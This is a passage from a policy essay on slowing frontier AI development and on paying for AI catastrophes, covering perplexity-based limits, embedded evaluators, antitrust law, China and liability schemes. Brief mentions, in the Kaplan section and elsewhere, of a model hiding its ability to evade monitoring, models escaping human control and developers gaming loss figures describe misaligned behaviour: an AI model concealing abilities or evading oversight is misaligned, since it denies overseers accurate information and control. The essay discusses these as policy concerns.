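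Häggström is right that two weeks gives little protection, but it does give staff some time to test a model before relying on it, and it may show other companies that a wait is practical. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The game of Alder and Birch would predict this gap, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

### OpenAI's capability limits

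OpenAI proposes "evolving" capability limits, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before each step up. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as developers can move a limit whenever they reach it. It would be less fair if they first had to pass a demanding test of their safeguards, but OpenAI has not specified one.

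A limit also needs a scale for comparing models. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the tokens that actually came next, then:

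perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N )

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower values are better. Developers usually measure it after pretraining and call it pretraining loss.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. A better model gives every token a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

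Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. A computer can store a token with a predicted probability of 1/2 in one bit and a token with a probability of 1/4 in two. The passage therefore takes six bits with the first model and four with the second. Pachocki thinks modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on huge amounts of data, so measuring the compressor should reveal more than any particular exam.

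### Why OpenAI favours perplexity

Limiting perplexity has some advantages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures gains in training efficiency. If engineers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a cap on computing power would let them build a better one, but a cap on perplexity would not. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training, long before the model can act as an agent.

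overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers might therefore agree that nobody will go below 0.70 until they can monitor their models to some agreed standard.

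Companies and government would need to agree on limits quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70, which would have taken nearly three years at the old rate, takes less than five months at the new one.

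Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which other developers cannot use. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In the example above, the first model needed six bits for four tokens, or 1.5 bits per token. If it had divided the same passage into three tokens, the same six bits would have given a score of 2 bits per token, and the model would have looked worse despite predicting the passage equally well. Evaluators could correct for this by measuring bits per character on a shared secret text. They would also want a large sample, because OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration may be a measurement error.

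### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that the loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

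Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Finally, he worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

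OpenAI's data supports the first objection. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, yet Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in their pretraining scores. A limit just below GPT-4's loss could have allowed nearly three years of progress. Cheating is a smaller problem if outside evaluators can inspect the training.

A more theoretical worry is that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose each question has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so it is always correct, but its perplexity is 1.96. Another gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one in ten wrong, but its perplexity is only about 1.11. This problem matters when choosing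 between two similar models, but much less when following a trend over several years.

Kaplan's criticism applies best to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers people fear, but they are harder to measure, and a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring. A sensible rule would trigger a safety review when any of the measures crossed its limit.

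### Limiting the computing used for improvement

Government could instead limit how much computing power a company spends on making its models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work would count toward such a limit. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but would also restrict safety research and running products for customers. Westover and Sheffield exclude some of that work, and in unclear cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

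The definition has to work when companies relabel their projects. A team that teaches a model to find flaws in code could call this security research, even though the same training might make the model better at writing the next model's code. A limit on computing power also restricts capabilities less as training methods improve, so it would work better alongside a capability limit than in place of one.

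Anthropic has started to publish some of the information such a rule would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A regulator would still need someone to check these numbers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

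In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would do this checking. They would have continuous access, work alongside staff, and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. With a 60-day wait, for instance, an evaluator could check records of which model each research team was using. An outside tester who receives only the finished model could not find this out.

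Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It plans to bring in people from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

In describing the job, Amodei says that evaluators report incidents but not who receives the reports. If the reports go only to managers, managers can ignore them. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it also has a duty to shareholders. Reporting directly to a government agency can prompt it to act, if it has the power to. Public reports help everyone else, but evaluators would have to leave out trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker.

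Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks listen to them because they could be heavily fined. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

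Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

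Karpf is right about authority, because a company that can send evaluators home would be most likely to do so when there was most to find. The Enron comparison is less fair to METR, whose staff took no money from OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR also published its finding about how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, so evaluators without legal powers can still inform the public.

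Karpf was objecting in September to a voluntary scheme. Amodei's November principles would make evaluators compulsory and let government block training, which answers much of Karpf's objection if the law also stops companies from choosing, paying or dismissing their own evaluators. Barring evaluators from working for a company for a few years after they evaluate it would help keep the prospect of a job there from influencing them, though it would also make evaluators harder to recruit. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf would prefer to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, and he expects strict enforcement to make them slow down by themselves.

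### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate this prohibition, because it has made no agreement with a rival.

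Suppose two rival AI companies, Alder and Birch, agree that neither will use or sell a new model for 90 days. Customers have to keep using older models, and neither company has to fear losing business to the other. A customer could sue, arguing that two rivals had agreed to limit output. The companies would reply that they were preventing a catastrophe.

That defence may fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could argue that their agreement is a temporary safety standard, which is a better argument than the engineers had but is not certain to succeed. A company that loses such a case can owe customers three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute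 executives for the worst violations.

Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, has each company adopt the common limits individually. This carries less legal risk than a signed agreement, but some risk remains. If one chief executive publicly offers to slow down if the others do, and the companies then slow down, a plaintiff could argue that they had an agreement. Sharing safety research is much less risky, because it does not keep a product from anyone.

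Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Government could provide it in several ways.

| Form of cover | How it would work | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The antitrust agencies publish the kinds of safety cooperation they do not expect to challenge | Courts, states and customers need not follow it |
| Review letter | The Justice Department examines one planned agreement and states whether it intends to sue | It can change its mind, and others can still sue |
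| Exemption | Congress protects agreements that meet set conditions | Companies might use the protection to avoid competing |
| Mandate | A law imposes the same wait or limit on every developer | A mistake in the law binds all of them |

Antitrust guidance is probably enough to let companies share test results and warnings. It is too weak to protect an agreement to delay valuable products, because the customers who lose most from the delay could still sue. An exemption from antitrust law would work, and the Defense Production Act is a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and in 2020 federal officials used it to let medical suppliers cooperate during the pandemic. An exemption for AI would need an expiry date and officials present at the companies' discussions. Otherwise, companies could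 use it to form the cartel that Cohere's chief executive fears.

A government mandate is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another and can still compete in every other way.

### Whether slowing down helps China

American law cannot slow Chinese developers, so a waiting period would shrink any lead American companies have. If they are six months ahead and the wait delays them by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate, they would lose about two-thirds of their lead, assuming Chinese companies keep improving at the same speed. A much longer wait would eliminate the lead.

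Amodei proposes slowing China as well. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, and protect American models from theft. He also wants it to crack down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model. Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports for this purpose.

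These measures could allow time for a domestic slowdown, but only while they work, and China has a strong incentive to build its own chips and find ways around the controls. A slowdown may also reduce the American lead by less than the simple calculation suggests. To the extent that Chinese developers learn by copying American models, they would have less to copy if American companies improved their models more slowly.

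In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) instead questions how much a lead is worth. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which abilities the lead would have to be in, how long it would have to last, or how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This last point is strong because the race argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system gets to use it, and the case for pacing rests on doubt about that assumption.

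A lead over China can still matter, because a model that was only somewhat better at hacking could do a lot of damage in the hands of a hostile government, even if it never escaped human control. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to limit how long the United States slows down alone, but not a strong reason to avoid slowing down at all.

### What an international agreement would need to verify

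The United States and China made a small start in September, when the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. A hotline would let either government warn the other about an escaped model, but neither could use it to check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

Promises to limit AI development would be much easier to check at large data centres, because these use enormous amounts of electricity and are visible from satellites, and because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Two governments could therefore declare their largest sites, count the chips and let inspectors visit. Finding small or hidden sites would be harder, particularly if training became more efficient.

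Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. From outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need tamper-proof records of the work, or monitoring devices that both sides trusted. To enforce a perplexity limit, they would also have to run an agreed test on the actual model, and a government might suspect them of trying to steal the model.

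Amodei's waiting period may be the hardest rule to verify abroad, because it restricts how a company uses a model it is allowed to have. Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could check compliance in California, but China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's evaluators that access to their leading developers. An early agreement would therefore do better to limit the number of chips at declared sites, even though chips are a cruder measure of progress than the measures Pachocki and Kaplan propose.

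## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe?

In the United States today, the victims of an AI catastrophe would probably bear most of the loss themselves unless Congress helped them. They could sue the developer, but a company cannot pay out more than it has, and the worst disasters could cost many times that. Nuclear power raises the same problem, and several proposals for AI borrow from the American law on nuclear accidents. That law makes the industry pay roughly the first $16 billion and guarantees victims nothing beyond that. A bill in Illinois, which OpenAI supported for a while, would have excused developers from paying for some of the largest disasters.

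### How a court decides whether a developer was careless

Tort liability is the duty under civil law to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. In most American cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts instead apply strict liability, under which the victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was.

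A developer cannot escape by showing that its rivals were just as careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none at the time, but the court still found fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for want of one. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

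B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If NIST publishes sensible guidance on managing AI risks and a developer ignores it, a victim's lawyer can cite the guidance to show what reasonable care required.

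### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Suppose Kestrel's developer has $50 billion, and Kestrel has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $200 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.05%.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Expected loss to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
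| Expected payment by the developer | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

By Hand's formula, the developer is negligent if it leaves the safeguard out, because the safeguard costs $200 million and would prevent $500 million in expected harm. But the developer can never pay more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $25 million. Managers who thought only about profit would leave the safeguard out. If the disaster happened, the victims would win in court but collect only five cents for every dollar they had lost.

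Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". In this example, the developer would need to have $400 billion to lose before the safeguard paid for itself (0.05% of $400 billion is $200 million). Investors value the largest developers at more than that, but this value is not cash, and it would collapse after a disaster. Managers also have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid killing people. Those reasons help, but tort law is supposed to influence companies whose managers need a further incentive.

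The market may also favour such companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the "winner's curse" to AI. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the developers that get ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on developers that do not expect an accident.

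The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have money. A court would add punitive damages for a smaller accident if the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing a hospital accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 million. Only one careless developer in 100 would end up in court over a hospital accident, so the court would have to charge that developer an extra $100 million to collect an average of $1 million per careless developer.

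The arithmetic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary wildly from case to case and thinks developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Such awards might also violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. And some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first.

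### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what they could owe after an accident and, in return, made sure some money would be available for victims. Congress extended the law for another 40 years in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

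The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owner of a nuclear plant buys $500 million of private cover for each site, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants.

The second layer comes from the owners of all the reactors in the scheme, who contribute up to $158 million per reactor if damage at one plant exceeds $500 million. They pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* counts 95 reactors, so this layer could provide up to about $15 billion. If a court finds that even this may not be enough, each owner can owe 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

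An accident that did $100 billion of damage would use up both layers:

| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 95 reactors at $158 million each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $83.7 billion | $100 billion |

The law does not oblige the government to pay for damage above the nuclear scheme's cap, although people often describe the government as the scheme's third layer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) does so when it recommends the scheme as a model for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), any payment above the cap would need congressional approval, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. *Senate Report 109-99* describes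 a promise that Congress will "thoroughly review" such an accident and take the necessary action, but a later Congress could approve any amount or none.

So the owners' liability is capped, and victims have only a political promise of compensation for damage above the cap. In the example, they can count on about 16 cents for each dollar of damage. They might also have to wait for it, because an owner need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the $15 billion takes more than six years.

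The second layer of the nuclear scheme does little to reward careful owners, because a company whose reactor melts down contributes the same $158 million as one whose reactors ran perfectly. But it gives owners a strong reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' mistakes. Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practice. In one case Trout describes, the Institute helped force out a chief executive by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored.

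Copying the second layer for AI would be difficult because the United States has only about five frontier developers. Each would owe $3 billion toward a $15 billion pool, or $20 billion toward a $100 billion pool. OpenAI was already making large losses in 2026. A catastrophe might also frighten customers away from every developer at once, so the members' income would fall just as they had to pay. A meltdown can turn the public against the other 94 reactors, but it does not shut them down in the same way.

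### Strict, capped and insured

In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes three changes to liability for AI catastrophes. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the hospital or contractor that used the model. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

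A legal cap on liability can increase how much harm a developer has to pay for. Kestrel's developer would go bankrupt at $50 billion, so its liability is already capped there in practice. If the law set the cap at $200 billion and required insurance up to that amount, victims could collect four times as much, and the insurer would have a reason to ask about safeguards.

Even $200 billion of cover would not make the safeguard worth buying in the worked case. The fair premium for that cover is $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the safeguard saves $100 million but costs $200 million. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would lead companies to do less, not take more care. That may be true when no better precaution exists, but in this case one does, and only a cap of $400 billion or more would make it save at least as much as it costs.

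No insurer could sell that much cover today. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover per company for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate. When losses exceed what insurers can cover, the choice is between leaving victims unpaid and involving the state.

### Trout's government indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers to cover. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

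The size of a run would depend on "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are. A run of 10^26 operations with methods four times as efficient as the old ones would count as 4 × 10^26. This would stop developers from avoiding the fee by finding better methods.

Trout describes the fee in words. Written as a formula, a fee that matched the risk would be

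fee = p₁ × D₁ + p₂ × D₂ + …

where p₁ is the chance that the model causes the first kind of disaster, D₁ is the damage the government would have to cover, and so on for each other kind. Officials would estimate the damage, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities.

In the worked case there is only one kind of disaster. The developer can pay $50 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves $950 billion for the government. Without the safeguard, the fee is 0.1% × $950 billion = $950 million. With the safeguard, it is 0.05% × $950 billion = $475 million. The developer saves $475 million in fees and $25 million in expected payments of its own, a total of $500 million, which equals the safeguard's value to society. The developer now gains by spending the $200 million on the safeguard.

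This result is the main attraction of the scheme, and it depends on the fee responding to what each developer does. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. But in one of his own sample survey questions, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing. A fee based on their answers would have the same flaw, because Kestrel's developer would pay the same with or without its safeguard. The experts would have to assess each developer separately, and someone would have to check what safeguards each one had and tell them.

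### Paying experts to be honest

Experts have little reason to think hard about a survey, and developers have a reason to answer it dishonestly. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how other experts will answer. The method pays people whose answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

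score for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 0.05%. On average, they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each expert who said yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or about 0.47. The average prediction for no is 75%, but 60% say no, so each of them scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22. The full method adds a second score for predicting the others' answers accurately.

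Experts have reason to answer honestly because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that belief than an expert who thinks the risk is low would. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts, which is why she expects it to score best.

A developer has a stronger incentive to lower its own fee than to score well. If its answer could lower its $950 million fee by 1%, lying would save it $9.5 million. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees, so he would also make sure that most respondents are independent experts. Participants would face heavy fines for coordinating their answers.

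The survey could be wrong even if everyone answers honestly. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, and there have been no AI catastrophes to check those beliefs against. If the experts all made the same mistake, their answers would produce a precise but useless number. Trout acknowledges that both this method and his plan for spending the money need more testing.

### Where the fees would go

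Trout would use the fees to help fund safety research, particularly research that could lower the risks developers pay for. The problem with such research is that every developer benefits from it whoever pays, so each would like someone else to pay. Under a system called quadratic financing, developers choose projects to support and government adds money according to a formula:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

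Here c₁ is the first developer's contribution, c₂ the second's, and so on. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which government adds $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the project gets $4 million and government adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful. A developer could also draw more government money by splitting its contribution among friendly organisations, though this would be easier to catch with five companies than with five thousand.

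If the fee is spent on research, it cannot also compensate victims. Research may still be the right use for it, since at $950 million per training run, it would take about 1,000 runs to cover one $1 trillion disaster. But taxpayers would have to pay for the disaster. The fee is in effect a tax on risk combined with a public promise to pay, and politicians who support it should describe it that way.

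### The 2026 insurance proposal

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* starts with private insurance and brings in government last. More than 30 people contributed, including insurance company staff and individuals at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Its lead author, Trout, now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger insurance market.

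Insurers already carry some AI risk unintentionally. A company's ordinary liability policy may neither explicitly cover nor exclude harm done by an AI agent, so the insurer could owe money for a risk it never priced. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business use of AI. One fault in a popular model could therefore produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which is what insurers fear most.

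Trout and colleagues expect insurers to react to an AI disaster as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they stopped covering terrorism. Builders and airlines that needed the cover could not operate normally until government stepped in. The attacks caused about $42 billion of property damage in today's money, but the total economic loss was about $150 billion. Much of the loss from an AI disaster could go uncompensated, because American courts rarely award damages to businesses that lost only income. A shop that closed for lack of customers would usually get nothing, even if the developer could afford to pay every claim.

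The proposal combines several sources of money for the largest losses. Developers would insure one another through a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, so they are unlikely to pay for much. Government would cover losses above a set amount, and in exchange could demand security measures, openness or a share of the premiums.

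| | Nuclear law | Trout's 2024 indemnity | 2026 insurance proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the largest losses | Congress decides afterwards | Government, by prior promise | Government, by prior promise |
| What sets the price | The same maximum per reactor in the second layer | Experts' estimates of the risk | Insurers' tests and inspections |
| Charge for the government's promise | None for the losses above the cap | A fee for each training run | Possibly a share of premiums |

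The insurers' approach has a practical advantage over the survey, because an inspector who visits Kestrel's developer can see whether the safeguard is working, and an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to send a good inspector. But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. If that limit is $10 billion, the safeguard reduces the insurer's expected payout by just $5 million, whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion. Trout's fee, by contrast, is based on the whole loss. The two methods would work better together, with inspectors reporting what safeguards exist and government charging for the risk that insurers don't cover.

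### Would cover make developers careless?

A government backstop is a promise to cover losses beyond what companies and insurers can pay. The usual objection to it is moral hazard, which means that insurance can make people take more risks because someone else will pay.

The worked case suggests that the danger depends largely on where the government's share begins. If it begins at $50 billion and the developer pays nothing for the backstop, the safeguard is still worth $25 million to the developer, because the developer was never going to pay the losses above $50 billion. If it begins at $10 billion, the safeguard is worth only 0.05% × $10 billion, or $5 million, so the backstop makes the developer less careful. Lawmakers should therefore set the starting point above everything that the developer and its insurers can pay.

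A free backstop would still encourage other people to take risks. A hospital that expected the government to pay for a disaster might connect Kestrel to more of its systems, and a bank might lend to the developer more cheaply. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard in the federal terrorism programme, which they describe as a plain subsidy.

The problem would remain even if the government promised nothing, because Congress would come under enormous pressure to help the victims after a catastrophe. Developers already benefit from the widespread expectation of this help without paying for it. That is a good reason to charge them now, but a badly designed fee could cost them little and still let them say they had paid for the right to take the risk.

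### Losses that money cannot repair

Compensation can pay to rebuild a power station, but it cannot undo deaths. Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about the cap on nuclear liability, which limits what the industry owes but not the harm a meltdown can do.

An insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Trout's fee avoids this problem because the developer pays before training begins, but the fee soon becomes too large to work as a price. American regulators value each life that a rule might save at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion. If experts thought a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $80 billion, and at one in 10,000 it would be $8 trillion.

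Few developers could pay the first fee and none could pay the second, so the formula would amount to a ban. Officials would probably respond by choosing a lower number for the damage. They would then be deciding how much extinction risk to allow, with less public debate than a law on the subject would get. For harms of this kind, giving someone the power to stop the training run would be more honest than arguing about how much to charge for it.

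### The Illinois liability shield

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill that would have created one for frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways: someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, without meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

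A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a report with the model that summarised its risk assessments.

The protocol must describe how the developer tests for danger and when it would act, but the bill sets no standard for how good the tests or safeguards must be. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, which must include access to the developer's models. The bill does not require a model to do well in the tests.

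The main fault is in the first condition, because recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious danger, which is much harder to prove than negligence. If Kestrel's developer had carelessly failed to see the value of the $200 million safeguard, it would have been negligent but perhaps not reckless. If it was not reckless, it would owe nothing under SB 3444 for the $1 trillion disaster, and even the $25 million incentive that tort law now provides would disappear.

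The thresholds would also give victims of larger disasters less protection than victims of smaller ones. A developer whose model seriously injured 99 people could face ordinary lawsuits, but a 100th serious injury could bring the accident under the shield. The victims could still sue the hospital or contractor that had used the model, but that defendant would usually have far less money than the developer.

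SB 3444 would have held AI companies to a looser standard than the ordinary rule of negligence, whereas courts apply a stricter one to explosives. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter at all when the activity is highly dangerous.

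### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI testified for the bill in April. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

A month later OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She wrote that the company had supported the bill because it might lead towards a consistent national standard, and that some people had taken OpenAI's silence about the safe harbour as support for it.

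This explanation is hard to accept because protection from liability was the central provision of a very short bill, and the official summary begins with it. The sponsor had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The company's lobbyists may have cared most about a national standard and accepted the shield as a bonus. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a leading developer was willing to accept some openness in exchange for protection from liability.

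The retreat still mattered because the bill lost its best-known supporter. The bill missed its deadline, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. It requires yearly outside audits.

A better safe harbour could protect a developer only from punitive damages, or only if an independent auditor had found its safeguards adequate, and could require it to carry insurance in either case. Victims would still receive some money, and companies would have a reason to accept the audit. The nuclear law was a similar bargain, in which owners had to provide $16 billion in exchange for a cap on their liability.

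### Fault or strict liability

Amodei wants liability to depend on fault. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". He opposes shielding companies from liability merely because they comply with AI legislation, but he also rejects the idea that liability alone can keep AI safe.

This is a much stronger position than the one in SB 3444, but it is weaker than the nuclear model in one respect. If a catastrophe happened even though the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the developer would owe the victims nothing under a rule based on fault, but would have to pay under strict liability. The difference matters because AI developers admit that they do not fully understand their technology, so "nobody could have known" would often be an honest defence.

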